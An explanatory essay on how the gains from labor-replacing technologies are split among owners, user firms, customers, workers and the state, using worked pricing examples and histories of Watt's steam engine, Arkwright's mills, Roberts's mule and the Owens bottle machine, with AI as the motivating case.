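# Who gains when one firm controls a general purpose technology that replaces labor

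## What does it mean to capture the gains from a machine that replaces workers?

A labor-replacing technology is a machine or computer program that does a task in place of a worker. Power looms replaced hand weavers, automatic exchanges replaced telephone operators, and artificial intelligence (AI) systems are now replacing some translators and customer service staff. When a machine does the work for less than the worker's pay, who captures the difference depends largely on the machine's price, which depends on whether one firm controls it or several firms sell something similar.

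The question is old, and most of the evidence concerns the owners of earlier inventions such as the steam engine, the telephone and the electric light. It is pressing again because several AI developers want to automate most paid work, a wider range of work than any machine controlled by a single firm has ever done. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, defines its goal as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

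### Replacing a worker, helping a worker

Some machines make workers better at their jobs instead of replacing them. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) illustrates the difference with electrical cabling. An electric cable stripper lets an electrician finish an installation sooner, but the electrician still does the installing. A robot that lays the cable by itself takes over the task, and the electrician's knowledge of cabling loses most of its market value, even if falling prices cause a boom in cabling work.

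In practice, one tool can do both. A machine can also replace a worker's knowledge without replacing the worker. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine an AI system that guides an untrained person through repairing an aircraft. American aircraft mechanics earned a median of $79,000 in 2024, and much of that pays for certified skill. With this system, an airline would still need someone to do the physical work, but it would have no reason to pay that person a mechanic's wage.

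A general purpose technology spreads across most of the economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in the industries that use it. The definition goes back to *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992), whose examples were the steam engine, the electric motor and the computer. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) uses the light bulb as an example of what the definition excludes. The light bulb made work safer and faster in nearly every workplace, but the improvement stopped once every workplace had one. The dynamo, which turns mechanical power into electricity, kept producing gains. At first factories only replaced their belts and shafts with wires and motors. Then they found that machines no longer had to stand in line with a central engine, and they rearranged the whole floor.

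A firm that sells dynamos can charge for the dynamo, but it's hard to see how it could charge for a better factory layout that somebody else later designed around it. So a general purpose technology tends to produce a lot of value that its owner can't capture.

A technology can replace labor without being general purpose. A cigarette-rolling machine puts hand rollers out of work, but it has no use outside the tobacco trade, so the rollers can look for jobs in industries it doesn't affect. Baily and colleagues conclude that generative AI, which produces text, code and images, is general purpose. If it also replaces labor on a large scale, it may be able to do the next jobs that displaced workers apply for.

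### What the owner owns

The owner is the firm that controls the technology and decides who may use it and at what price. Historically, that control often came from a patent, a legal right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited number of years. In exchange, the inventor publishes how the invention works. A patent can create a monopoly, a market with a single seller, but only for the invention itself. The owner still competes with people who do the job by hand and with anyone who designs a different machine for the same job.

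A monopolist can earn rents, which are profits above the normal return. The normal return is what investors could have expected from putting the same money into something equally risky. A developer that spent billions on research and earns billions back may therefore be earning no rents.

Surplus, or simply the gains, means the total saving or added value that a technology creates, before anyone divides it up. Five parties have a claim on it:

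- the owner, through the price it charges;
- the firms that use the machine, through lower costs;
- consumers, through lower prices for what those firms sell;
- workers, who lose a wage and may or may not find another;
- the state, through taxes.

The same person can be a worker, a shareholder and a customer. A clerk who loses her job to the machine, but who owns shares in the machine's owner through a pension fund and shops at a firm that uses the machine, loses as a worker and gains a little as a shareholder and as a customer. For most people, the wage is worth much more than either of these gains.

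### One job at three prices

Suppose a firm pays $60,000 a year to have a person do a job. A machine can do the job equally well for a total of $6,000 a year, including electricity, repairs, a share of the research that went into the machine, and a normal return to the investors. The saving is $54,000 a year. Because the $6,000 already includes the normal return, anything the machine's owner charges above it is rent.

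As long as nobody else sells such a machine, the owner competes only with the worker, so it can charge just under $60,000 and the firm will still slightly prefer the machine. The owner then keeps almost all of the $54,000.

The owner might instead charge $24,000. It would then earn $18,000 above cost, a third of the saving, and the firm would keep the other $36,000. James Watt struck a similar bargain when he charged users of his steam engine a third of the value of the fuel it saved. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's finance chief, Friar (2026), expects licensing and outcome-based pricing to "share in the value created".

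Now suppose a rival builds a less efficient machine that costs $10,000 a year in total. The rival can undercut any higher price, so the price falls to about $10,000. The original owner still makes $4,000, because its machine is that much cheaper to run, but this is only about 7% of the saving. By coincidence, that is roughly the share that the economist William Nordhaus estimated American innovators keep at first, according to the NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* If the rival's machine were just as good, the price would drop to $6,000 and the owner's rents would vanish.

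| Yearly price of the machine | Owner keeps | Owner's share of the saving | Left for the firm and its customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just under $60,000 | Just under $54,000 | Nearly all | Almost nothing |
| $24,000 | $18,000 | 33% | $36,000 |
| $10,000 | $4,000 | 7% | $50,000 |

Economists call the owner's initial share of the gains the appropriability ratio. AI buyers already use rivals to push it down. *OpenAI's CFO pitches a new way to measure AI's value* (Axios, 2026) reports that companies increasingly route work to cheaper models.

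The example assumes a fixed amount of work, but in real markets the amount can change with the price. At $59,900 a firm has little reason to switch to the machine. At $24,000 it may find uses for the machine that it would never have hired a person for. If every old job turned into four machine jobs at the lower price, the owner would earn four times $18,000, or $72,000, per old job, compared with about $54,000 at the higher price. So a monopolist may choose a lower price even without competition. Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *The Price of Intelligence*, modeled a single firm whose AI does a job at half the human cost, and found that its most profitable price at the outset was about a third below the old wage. The size of the discount depends on how strongly demand responds to price. For some work, such as preparing tax returns, demand may hardly respond at all because a firm needs only a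 limited number.

### From the firm to its customers

Any gains the machine's owner does not capture go first to the firm using the machine. Whether that firm passes any of them on depends on its competitors. The part of a cost saving that reaches buyers as lower prices is called pass-through.

Suppose the $60,000 job consists of handling 6,000 insurance claims a year, or $10 of labor per claim. With the machine at $24,000, the cost falls to $4. If many claims-handling firms can buy the machine on the same terms, they will undercut each other until the whole $6 saving has gone to the insurers who pay them. Whether the insurers pass it on to policyholders depends on competition in insurance. If only one firm has the machine, it can keep charging the old price, or cut it by fifty cents to win a contract, and keep the rest of the saving.

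A firm can pass through to its customers only the saving it gets. With the machine at $59,900, the cost per claim falls by less than two cents, so even the fiercest competition among claims handlers can't lower prices by more than that. Athey and Scott Morton (2025) describe this as one of their main worries in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*. In their model, a dominant AI supplier can leave workers with lower wages while the prices they pay as shoppers don't reflect the fall in labor costs.

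### When the saving is a gain to society

The $54,000 is new wealth for the owner, the firm and its customers together, but it is new wealth for society as a whole only if the displaced worker finds other work worth as much.

The machine does the worker's job using $6,000 of resources, which frees the worker to do something else. Society therefore gains whatever that something else is worth, minus $6,000. If the worker moves to another job worth $60,000, society gains the full $54,000. If the new job is worth $40,000, society gains $34,000. If the worker never works again and gets no value from the free time, society is $6,000 worse off, because it now spends resources on work that a willing person was already doing. In all these cases the owner and its customers still split $54,000, and the difference between that and society's gain is the worker's loss.

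This matters because displaced workers end up worse off on average, as Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) found in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*. Some jobs pay more than the same person could earn elsewhere, for example because of a union contract or because the employer pays extra to keep staff from slacking or quitting. Firms have the strongest incentive to automate these jobs because they save the whole wage, including the premium. Using American data from 1980 to 2016, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation pushed workers out of jobs that paid about 35% more than their next best option.

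In the example, a 35% premium on the $60,000 job means the worker's next best option is worth about $44,400, so society's gain shrinks from $54,000 to $38,400. That's still large, because the machine is so cheap. If the machine cost $50,000 instead, the firm would still save $10,000 by buying it, but society would lose $5,600. Many real savings were presumably closer to this smaller amount, which would help explain why so much of the productivity gain was lost. Automation's cost savings raised total factor productivity (output per unit of labor and capital combined) by 3% over the period, and Acemoglu and Restrepo calculate that the loss of well-paid jobs cancelled 60 to 90% of that. These estimates come from a model that treats the wage premiums as fixed and unrelated to skill, and a critic could attack either assumption, but the direction of the effect doesn't depend on the exact figure.

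Between 2023 and 2025, 3.3 million people in the United States lost jobs they had held for at least three years, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026). In January 2026, 66.1% of them had work again. Among those who had moved from one full-time job to another, about 49% earned at least as much as before, down from about 62% in the survey two years earlier. The survey counts plant closures and slack business along with abolished positions, so it is weak evidence about machines in particular. But it shows that many displaced workers do not find work worth as much elsewhere, even with no economy-wide replacement of labor under way.

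The number of people looking for work at once also matters, since one displaced claims handler barely affects wages elsewhere. If a machine displaces most claims handlers, bookkeepers and call center staff within a few years, they compete for the same remaining jobs and push down pay there, even for people no machine replaced. Athey and Scott Morton treat other sectors' ability to absorb displaced workers as one of the factors that decide whether a country gains from AI at all.

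### The state's share

The state takes no part in bargaining over the machine's price, but the outcome affects how much tax it collects. Suppose profits and wages are both taxed at a flat 20%. If the owner and the firm keep the whole $54,000 between them and both pay tax in the same country, the state collects $10,800 however they split it. But it loses the $12,000 that the worker used to pay, until the worker finds a new job.

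The split matters a great deal when the owner is abroad. If the owner pays its taxes in another country and charges just under $60,000, the worker's government collects almost nothing on the saving. If the owner charges $10,000, the firm saves $50,000, and the government collects the same 20% on that, or $10,000. Athey and Scott Morton build their model around this case, in which a country imports AI and the fees go abroad.

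Even a government that can tax the owner may find too little to tax in the early years. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) concludes that until the AI is productive enough, a tax on a monopolist's profits can't by itself raise enough to leave everyone at least as well off. In the example, a machine that costs $58,000 brings its owner at most $2,000 a year, far less than the $15,600 that the displaced worker loses on the 35% estimate.

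Most of these sums depend on the price of the machine. An owner with a new machine and a sound patent at first competes only with the worker, and can charge up to $60,000. In most of the cases that historians have studied, someone eventually offers a substitute. How long does the price stay near $60,000, and what moves it toward $10,000?

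## How long did the rents from Watt's steam engine last?

James Watt's patent on his steam engine ran for 31 years, from 1769 to 1800, but it paid well for far fewer years. His firm left a large archive of letters and accounts, so historians can follow the engine's price from the first contracts to the last lawsuits.

In Cornwall, where the firm made most of its early profits, the engine saved coal rather than labor. It pumped water out of copper and tin mines, replacing an older steam engine that used more fuel. The case is therefore good evidence of how an owner and its customers split a saving and what ended the owner's share, but it offers little evidence of what happens to replaced workers.

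### The patent and the Act of 1775

Thomas Newcomen built the older engine in 1712. Steam filled a cylinder, cold water condensed it, and the pressure of the air outside pushed the piston into the vacuum. The cold water also chilled the cylinder, so every stroke used coal to heat the same metal again. Watt condensed the steam in a separate vessel, the condenser, so the cylinder could stay hot. The old engine's waste hardly mattered at coal mines, where fuel was cheap, but it mattered more at Cornish mines, which had to bring their coal from Wales by sea.

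Watt was already in debt when he received his patent in January 1769, and he gave up two thirds of it to a financial backer. In 1772 that share passed, in payment of another debt, to Matthew Boulton, a Birmingham manufacturer of buttons and other metal goods, according to O'Sullivan's *Power & Profit* (2021). Boulton wanted protection before he built up the business. A workman had already stolen and sold the plans of an early engine, according to the Hopkin Thomas Project's *Watt's Partnership with Boulton*. An ordinary British patent lasted 14 years, so Watt's would have expired in 1783. Boulton lobbied Parliament, which passed an Act in 1775 extending the patent to 1800.

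Boldrin and Levine (2008), in *James Watt*, cite an estimate that the business had broken even by 1783, and conclude that the partners did not need such a long patent. But the original patent would also have run out in 1783. Without the Act extending it, the partners would have recovered their costs and then faced competition, with little to show for the risk. The risk was considerable. In a 1778 letter quoted in *Capitalization of the Firm of Boulton & Watt*, Watt complained that he could not find a Cornish banker who would lend £500 on the security of the engine. Boldrin and Levine's stronger argument is that the Act can't have encouraged the invention itself, which Watt had made ten years earlier.

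### A third of the coal saved

Until the mid-1790s Boulton and Watt manufactured little besides a few key engine parts. A mine bought most of the components and built the engine house, while the partners supplied drawings, supervision and some of the valves, at cost. Their profit came from an annual usage fee equal to a third of the value of the coal the mine saved by not running a Newcomen engine. A mine could also pay ten years' fees at once and owe nothing more.

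O'Sullivan reproduces the partners' calculation for Chasewater mine in 1777. Their engine would lift 100 gallons per stroke at 12 strokes a minute, or 1,728,000 gallons a day. It would burn 2.5 weys of coal a day (a wey was 64 bushels, a little over two tons), while two old engines would burn 6.5 weys for the same work. Coal cost about £2.575 a wey, and the partners' yearly total implies 300 working days.

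| Chasewater mine, per year | Two old engines | Watt's engine |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | £5,020 | £1,930 |
| Fee to Boulton and Watt | none | £1,030 |
| Total | £5,020 | £2,960 |

The mine would save £3,090 on coal, hand over £1,030 and keep £2,060.

The weak point of the bargain was the comparison with the Newcomen engine in the first column. Cornwall soon had only one Newcomen engine still working, so somebody had to estimate how much coal the others would have burned. To do this, a committee watched two of them at Poldice mine for 61 days in 1778. They burned 14,080 bushels of coal while working pumps 17 inches wide and 348 feet deep at six strokes a minute. The civil engineer William Pole (1844) prints the committee's report in *A Treatise on the Cornish Pumping Engine*.

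Engineers summarized such results as an engine's "duty", the number of pounds of water it raised one foot for each bushel (84 pounds) of coal. At Poldice, each stroke raised about 540 pounds of water 348 feet, and the engine made 8,640 strokes a day. Over 61 days, that gives a duty of about 7 million.

The engineer John Smeaton had raised the duty of Newcomen engines to nearly 10 million in the early 1770s, while Watt's first engines reached about 18 million. Watt's engine saved 61% of the coal used by a 7 million engine, but about 44% of the coal used by one of Smeaton's. A third of the first saving equals about two thirds of the second, so a mine that could have built a Smeaton engine was giving up a much larger share of its saving than the third in the contract. The partners told Smeaton that they left his engines out of the comparison unless they could charge more than a third.

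O'Sullivan goes further, arguing that the partners were charging for savings on coal that nobody would have bought. At Poldice, in 1785 and 1786, coal for a Newcomen engine would have cost three or four times what the mine actually spent, and the mine would have closed rather than pay it. By the partners' tables, the fee for one Poldice engine was 80% to 100% of its actual coal bill. The same problem can arise in the $60,000 example. The worker's wage is the most a firm will pay for the machine only if the firm would otherwise have hired the worker. If the job is worth only $20,000 to the firm, it won't pay more than that for the machine.

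### What the partners collected

Boulton and Watt built 49 pumping engines in Cornwall between 1777 and 1801, but the money came slowly. In 1782, thirteen years after the patent, the engine had still made no profit, and the partners sometimes had to get the money for workmen's wages from friends, according to Smiles's Victorian biography *Lives of Boulton and Watt*. The fees due that year were £4,320. In 1784 Boulton predicted £12,000 a year from Cornwall alone. The best year, 1786, brought £9,241, and payments then fell fairly steadily until they stopped in the 1790s.

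Pole repeats a report that the partners took nearly £180,000 out of the county for coal savings. That would average about £7,800 a year over 23 years, which is hard to reconcile with annual receipts that peaked at £9,241 and were almost nothing in several years, unless the settlements that followed the lawsuits were very large.

The rents began to decline while the patent was in force, at first mainly because Watt's customers in Cornwall were in financial trouble. Cornish mines were deep and expensive, and from the late 1770s they had to compete with new surface mines on Anglesey, in Wales, which needed no steam engines to reach the ore. British copper output rose by 76% between 1777 and 1786, and Anglesey supplied more of the increase than Cornwall did. Demand did not keep up, and by 1787 every major Cornish mine except one was making heavy losses.

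Mine owners who were losing money demanded lower fees and often got them. Smiles reports that Chacewater's dues fell from £2,500 a year to £1,000. Poldice replaced the monthly fee with a fixed payment, first £1,500 a year and then £2,000. Owners also complained about the monthly fee, which was highest in winter, when there was most water to pump and the mines produced least. Few of them could follow how it was calculated. Boulton once proposed tying the fee to each mine's profits, but he worried that the owners would doctor their accounts to show losses, and the partners never tried it.

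Boulton also tried to raise the price of copper. In 1785 he helped set up the Cornish Metal Company, which bought all of Cornwall's ore at a fixed price and agreed with the Anglesey mines to divide the market. Higher prices would have let the Cornish mines keep paying for their engines. Instead, buyers turned to imports, unsold copper piled up, and the company sharply cut what it paid for ore. The mines asked Boulton and Watt to suspend their fees, the partners refused, and the mines stopped their engines.

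In October 1787 some 400 miners marched on Truro to protest that the engines had stopped. Their pay depended on the value of the ore they dug, and without the engines pumping, they had no ore to dig. O'Sullivan calls the engine "labour-augmenting" in Cornwall for this reason. North Downs, a mine that closed the following year, had employed more than 1,000 people.

### Rivals and the courts

Cornish engineers had meanwhile begun to build their own engines. Jonathan Hornblower patented a compound engine in 1781, which used the steam twice, in one cylinder and then in another. His first engine, near Bristol, performed poorly at first. From 1791 he built engines for several Cornish mines, whose owners hoped to avoid the fee. Edward Bull sold a simplified Watt engine without the rocking beam.

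Nuvolari's *Collective Inventions* describes how broadly Watt interpreted his patent. In a notice in the Bristol newspapers, Watt claimed the closed cylinder, the use of steam to push the piston, the steam jacket, the separate condenser, the air pump and even the oil or grease that sealed the piston. An engine without any of these six features would have been more or less a Newcomen engine. Hornblower believed the patent covered only the condenser, but he later found that his engine needed a condenser to work well. When he asked Parliament to extend his own patent, as it had extended Watt's, Boulton and Watt opposed him and Parliament refused.

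The partners first sued over the clearest copies. One defendant, Bull, argued that Watt's patent was invalid because it didn't describe the invention adequately. Another was Hornblower's brother Jabez, who was building unlicensed engines in London. In 1799 the courts upheld the patent. The partners then sent injunctions to the other users of unlicensed engines, who agreed to settle. O'Sullivan found that the partners eventually received money from Cornwall for the 1790s only through such legal action.

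The patent's owner won completely in court a year before the patent expired. But competition had begun in Cornwall around 1791, and the victory mostly let the owner collect unpaid fees. The rents from Cornwall had been substantial for perhaps ten years.

### Cornwall after 1800

When the patent expired, Cornish mines stopped ordering from Boulton and Watt, and the firm called its local agent back to Birmingham. The mines now kept the whole saving on coal. Fuel efficiency did not immediately improve. Mine owners were content to be rid of the fee and neglected their engines for about a decade.

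That changed in 1811, when a group of mine managers began publishing their engines' performance every month in *Lean's Engine Reporter*. Engineers could see whose designs worked best and copy them. In 1812 Richard Trevithick installed an engine that used high-pressure steam and let it expand in the cylinder. He did not patent the design, and it became the standard in the county.

| Pumping engine | Duty (millions) |
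|---|---|
| Newcomen engines at Poldice, 1778 | about 7 |
| Newcomen engines improved by Smeaton, 1770s | up to about 10 |
| Watt's engine, early | 18 |
| Watt's engine, fully developed | 26 |
| Cornish engines, average around 1821 | 28 |
| Cornish engines, average by 1844 | above 50 |
| Best Cornish engines by 1844 | above 100 |

The coal needed to raise the same amount of water fell by about three quarters between Watt's best engines and the best engines of 1844, and no single owner could charge for the improvement. The figures come mostly from Pole and from Nuvolari's *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (2001).

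Rival mines had reasons to share what they knew. Investors usually held shares in several mines, so they gained when engines improved across the district. Mines hired engineers job by job, so good published results helped engineers win work. Nuvolari adds that mine owners remembered Boulton and Watt. When the engineer Arthur Woolf offered his patented engine in Cornwall for a share of the fuel saved, most mine owners waited until his patent expired in 1818. Nuvolari shows in *Data for engineering design* that Cornwall's share of British steam patents fell from about 9% up to 1812 (counting Woolf's) to below 1% over the next forty years.

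Boulton and Watt's firm survived the end of its patent. It had moved into manufacturing, and mills and other factories had replaced the Cornish mines as its main market. Boldrin and Levine quote a nineteenth-century account in which competitors aimed for cheapness, while the firm "kept up their price and had increased orders" for many years. So some rents outlasted the patent, but they came from the firm's head start and the quality of its engines. The firm could no longer collect anything on engines that others built.

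### Did the patent hold steam back?

A patent that delays better machines harms customers beyond the fee they pay. Boldrin and Levine argue that Watt's patent caused such a delay on a large scale. They estimate that Britain added about 750 horsepower of steam engines a year during the patent and more than 4,000 a year in the thirty years after it. They also say that engineers such as Trevithick and Woolf held back their improvements until the patent expired in 1800 because they had seen what happened to Hornblower.

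Boldrin and Levine's horsepower comparison doesn't show that Watt's patent slowed the growth of steam power, though it may have. They start from 5,000 horsepower in 1760, nine years before the patent, and put the total at 35,000 in 1800. Their figure of 100,000 for 1815 is the midpoint between estimates for 1800 and 1830, which implies about 165,000 in 1830. On these numbers, steam power grew by about 5% a year both before and after 1800. The yearly additions were larger after 1800 because the total was growing at the same rate from a larger base.

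It is also doubtful that Watt's patent held back a better engine by Hornblower. Boldrin and Levine call Hornblower's engine superior to Watt's, but Nuvolari rates its final version, which used Watt's condenser, as roughly equal to a Watt engine in good condition, because compounding brings little benefit at low pressure. Nuvolari still agrees that the patent did harm, because engineers improve the many parts of a steam engine one after another, and whoever controls a necessary part can stop work on all the rest.

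The strongest reply concerns high-pressure steam, the main source of the later gains. Selgin and Turner (2011), in *Strong Steam, Weak Patents, or the Myth of Watt's Innovation-Blocking Monopoly, Exploded*, accept that high-pressure steam developed only after 1800 but blame other causes, including a widespread belief that the engines were too dangerous. They suggest that the patent may even have sped up development by giving Trevithick a reason to look for a design outside it. The two sides also disagree about the law. Boldrin and Levine treat the patent as covering every kind of steam engine. Selgin and Turner argue that the law of the time did not allow a patent on a general idea, so Watt's covered only the condenser itself (summarized in Organizations and Markets' *Intellectual Steam*, 2010). A high-pressure engine can work without a condenser by releasing its used steam into the air.

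Even a narrow patent can deter rivals if its owners sue readily or refuse to license. The economist Frederic Scherer, quoted by Boldrin and Levine, concluded that Boulton and Watt's refusal to license other engine makers "clearly retarded" improvements. But Bottomley (2021), in *Did James Watt's Patent(s) Really Delay the Industrial Revolution?*, uses new archival material to argue that the partners were reluctant to go to court and "ultimately willing" to license. Both could be right if the partners became more willing to license over time.

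Evidence from the rest of Britain supports Selgin and Turner. Outside Cornwall, manufacturers kept choosing Watt's low-pressure engine until at least the late 1840s, nearly fifty years after the patent expired. William Fairbairn, an engineer who spent years recommending high pressure to them, wrote of their "fears and prejudices". Others did not believe the Cornish results. In 1838 one engineer calculated from the theory of heat then current that no steam engine could exceed a duty of 44 million, which the best Cornish engines had already passed. Coal was also cheaper in the manufacturing districts, so manufacturers had less to gain from saving it. If the patent's expiry had been enough for high-pressure steam to spread, manufacturers should have adopted it much sooner, and adoption in Cornwall should not have taken until 1811.

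The patent made efficient engines more expensive in Cornwall and probably discouraged some rivals in the 1790s. This evidence is too weak to support the claim that the patent set back the whole industrial revolution by decades.

### The partners' share of the whole gain

While the patent lasted, the partners were nominally due a third of the coal saving. Reductions and unpaid fees lowered what they received, while the generous Newcomen comparison raised their share of the mines' real saving. Their share is smaller over a longer period. If the Chasewater saving had stayed at £3,090 a year from 1777 to 1850, and the partners had collected every payment until 1800, they would have received about a tenth of the total. Discounting future money at 5% a year, as an investor in 1777 might have done, raises this to a little under a quarter. Counting the improvements made after 1811 would lower both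 figures.

Steam added little to the British economy while Watt's patent was in force. Nick von Tunzelmann estimated that national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1% lower without Watt's engine and about 0.2% lower without any steam engines. *The Making of Steam Power Technology* (Nuvolari, 2004) treats his 1978 book as the exhaustive study of the subject. In a 2004 study of steam as a general purpose technology, Nicholas Crafts estimated that it added about 0.01 percentage points a year to British labor productivity growth between 1760 and 1800, and 0.02 between 1800 and 1830. The contribution rose to about 0.2 points between 1830 and 1850 and nearly 0.4 between 1850 and 1870, when railways and steamships were spreading, at least half a century after Watt's patent expired.

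## Who gained from patented machines built to replace workers?

Watt's engine mostly saved coal, but four other patented inventions or families of machines, in the cotton, glass and shoe industries, saved wages. The patent owners charged for them in different ways.

| Machine | Work it took over | How the owner charged | What happened to the owner's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arkwright's spinning and carding machines, 1769 and 1775 | Spinning cotton at home, and preparing it | Ran his own mills and sold licences | One patent expired in 1783 and a court cancelled the other in 1785 |
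| Roberts's self-acting mule, 1825 and 1830 | Guiding a spinning mule by hand | Sold the machines | Lasted beyond 1839 through an extension, with little profit |
| Owens bottle machine, 1903 | Gathering glass and blowing bottles | Licensed it by type of bottle, for a royalty | A rival machine broke it from about 1917, and the two owners then pooled their patents |
| United Shoe Machinery's machines, from 1899 | Shaping, sewing and finishing shoes | Leased them | Lasted until antitrust rulings in the 1950s and 1960s |

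### Arkwright's cotton machines

Before the 1760s women spun cotton at home, one thread at a time. The machines English cotton workers used were then nearly as simple as those in India, according to Baines (1835), reprinted in *Edward Baines on the Mechanization of Spinning*. Richard Arkwright, a Lancashire barber and wig maker, patented a spinning frame in 1769. Its pairs of rollers, each turning faster than the last, stretched the cotton thin, and its spindles twisted it into many threads at once. He built a water-powered mill at Cromford in Derbyshire in 1771. In 1775 he patented machines for carding (combing raw cotton into a loose rope) and other steps before spinning, according to the bookseller Elton Engineering Books.

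Arkwright ran the machines in his own mills and also sold other manufacturers the right to use them, usually for at least a thousand spindles. A small frame would have worked in a cottage, so this condition helped move spinning into factories. In 1782 he told Parliament that his licensees had spent at least £60,000, and that he and his partners had spent more than £12,000 over five years before making any profit. He was asking for a longer patent, so he had reason to stress the costs. Parliament did not extend it, and the spinning patent expired in 1783.

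Lancashire manufacturers had meanwhile built carding machines without paying Arkwright. He sued in 1781 and lost because his patent described the machines too obscurely for anyone to build them from it. In February 1785 he won a second case, with James Watt among his witnesses. The manufacturers now faced large bills, and the Attorney General asked the Court of King's Bench to cancel the patent. The trial took place on 25 June 1785, according to the title page of the Wellcome Collection's *The trial of a cause instituted by Richard Pepper Arden*. The judge, Francis Buller, told the jury that the machines were not new and, more forcefully, that Arkwright had failed to disclose how they worked in return for his monopoly.

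Richard Arkwright stayed rich after he lost the patent. He still had his mills and a head start, and he left a fortune of about half a million pounds when he died in 1792. But anyone could now copy the machines, and Britain had 143 water-powered cotton mills by a 1788 count. The price of a pound of fine yarn fell from 38 shillings in 1786 to under 7 in 1807. Much of that drop came from Samuel Crompton's spinning mule, which he had never patented, so cloth makers and their customers got most of the saving.

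The hand spinners had no union and worked in their own homes, so they had nobody to bargain with. In 1779 machine breakers destroyed Arkwright's mill at Birkacre in Lancashire, according to History of Information. Baines reports that rioters around Blackburn that year spared spinning jennies, hand-turned machines with several spindles, if they had twenty spindles or fewer. They wrecked larger jennies and anything that ran on water or horse power, which suggests that they objected more to losing work to factories than to machinery itself. The mills hired mostly children and young people, often far from where the hand spinners lived. Hand weavers did well for a time because cheap yarn created more weaving than they could handle, but power looms later took over that work too.

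### Roberts's self-acting mule

Crompton's mule stretched and twisted the thread by moving a heavy carriage back and forth. By the 1820s steam drove part of the cycle, but a skilled man still had to push the carriage back and wind the yarn evenly. These spinners earned good wages, and when they struck, the whole mill stopped.

During one such strike, a group of manufacturers went to the Manchester machine makers Sharp, Roberts and Co. and asked for a mule that would work by itself. Richard Roberts, the firm's engineer, knew nothing about spinning and turned them down. They had to come three times, according to Grace's Guide, an online history of British industry. Roberts patented a self-acting mule in March 1825, and the firm eventually made hundreds of them, according to the Science Museum Group's *Roberts, Richard*.

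Richard Roberts gained very little from his self-acting mule. The 1825 version failed, and the improved machine of 1830 took £12,000 to develop. By 1839 the firm had recovered only £7,000 in profits, and it won an extension of the patent on that basis, according to Grace's Guide. It was still £5,000 short of its costs, so it had earned no rents.

Richard Roberts's self-acting mule competed mainly with the older hand mule, not with rival inventors' machines. The only other self-acting mule with any success was invented by James Smith of Deanston, and manufacturers built it in small numbers, according to *Cotton mule spinning after Richard Roberts* (2023). Machine makers kept improving the hand mule, which spun fine yarn better, and built it in considerable numbers until the 1860s. Mill owners could also use Roberts's machine as a threat when they bargained over wages, and he had no way of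 charging for that. Andrew Ure, who wrote admiringly about factories in 1835, thought the main purpose of the invention was to discipline workers.

The economic historian William Lazonick showed in a 1979 study of the self-acting mule that grown men kept the job of spinning, under the new title of "minder", although mill owners had hoped to put women or boys on the machines at low pay. Minders hired their own assistants and paid them out of their piece rates. The machine had removed most of the skill from the work, but the minders' unions still controlled who could do it. The unions also negotiated printed lists of rates with the employers, and the Oldham list of 1875 gave the men a share of the gain when the machines ran faster. Minders were still among the best-paid workers in cotton at the end of the century.

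### The Owens bottle machine

American bottle blowers had a stronger union than the spinners and lost far more. Wheeler (1911), in *The Passing of the Glass Blower*, called the bottle blower the "aristocrat" of the labor world and thought no American craft had ever enjoyed better conditions. In 1905 blowers earned about $7 a day. According to the University of Toledo, a blower gathered molten glass on a pipe and blew bottles one at a time, while at least three boys opened molds and carried the hot glass.

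Michael Owens had started in the glass trade at ten as one of the boys who worked with the blowers. He and his backers spent over $500,000 on his automatic bottle machine, according to the University of Toledo's *Owens the Innovator*. The machine sucked glass from the furnace straight into the mold, replacing both the blower and the boys. In 1906 the company put the labor cost of a gross (144) of pint beer bottles at 10 cents, compared with $1.47 by hand.

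At first the company leased the machines and gave each licensee the sole right to make one type of bottle, such as beer and soda bottles or milk bottles. Around 1909 it realized that it had shut itself out of the bottle business, according to a history published by the bottle collectors' federation, FOHBC (2010). In 1912, worried about antitrust law, it handed ownership of the machines to the licensees. Over the next two years it begged them for permission to make bottles on the machines it had invented. Only Thatcher, the milk bottle maker, agreed, in return for a cut in its royalty from 40 cents a gross to between 10 and 15.

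These royalties allow a rough estimate of the owner's share of the savings. In 1906 a gross of pint milk bottles cost 10 cents in labor on the Owens machine and 75 cents on a semi-automatic machine, which still needed a man to feed it glass. A royalty of 40 cents was about 60% of that 65-cent saving, and a royalty of 10 to 15 cents was about a fifth. The saving leaves out the cost of the machine, so the true shares were higher. The saving had also shrunk by 1913, since semi-automatic machines had become much cheaper to run.

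Bottle makers shut out by exclusive licences faced ruin unless they could get a competing machine, so they paid for extensive research, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio found in *United States v. Hartford-Empire Co* (1942). That research produced the gob feeder, which dropped a measured lump of glass into an ordinary bottle-forming machine. It suited short runs of different bottles better than the Owens machine did, and it became a commercial success around 1917, ending about thirteen years of Owens's sole control of automatic bottle making.

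Customers benefited from the competition only briefly. Owens bought gob feeder patents and fought the main rival, Hartford, in the courts and the Patent Office. In April 1924 the two companies settled and shared their patents. Hartford then licensed feeders by type of bottle, as Owens had done. By 1938 machines licensed under the pooled patents made 94% of the glass containers produced on feeders and forming machines, according to the Supreme Court, which upheld the antitrust case in 1945. The pool lasted longer than Owens's original monopoly.

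Bottle buyers still got part of the saving. The average price of a gross of bottles fell from $2.80 in 1904 to $2.70 in 1914, while wholesale prices of manufactured goods rose 17%, according to Stern (1927), in *Productivity of Labor in the Glass Industry*, a study for the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics. By 1925 bottles cost about a third less than in 1899, relative to other manufactured goods. Part of that drop may reflect a changing mix of bottles.

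### What the glass blowers could bargain for

In 1905 about 9,000 Americans blew bottles by hand. That number fell to about 2,000 by 1917, when 200 Owens machines were running, and to about 1,000 by 1924. Another 2,000 men ran semi-automatic machines in 1917, but gob feeders eliminated most of those jobs within a few years. At least half of the hand blowers at work in 1907 had lost their skilled jobs by 1917.

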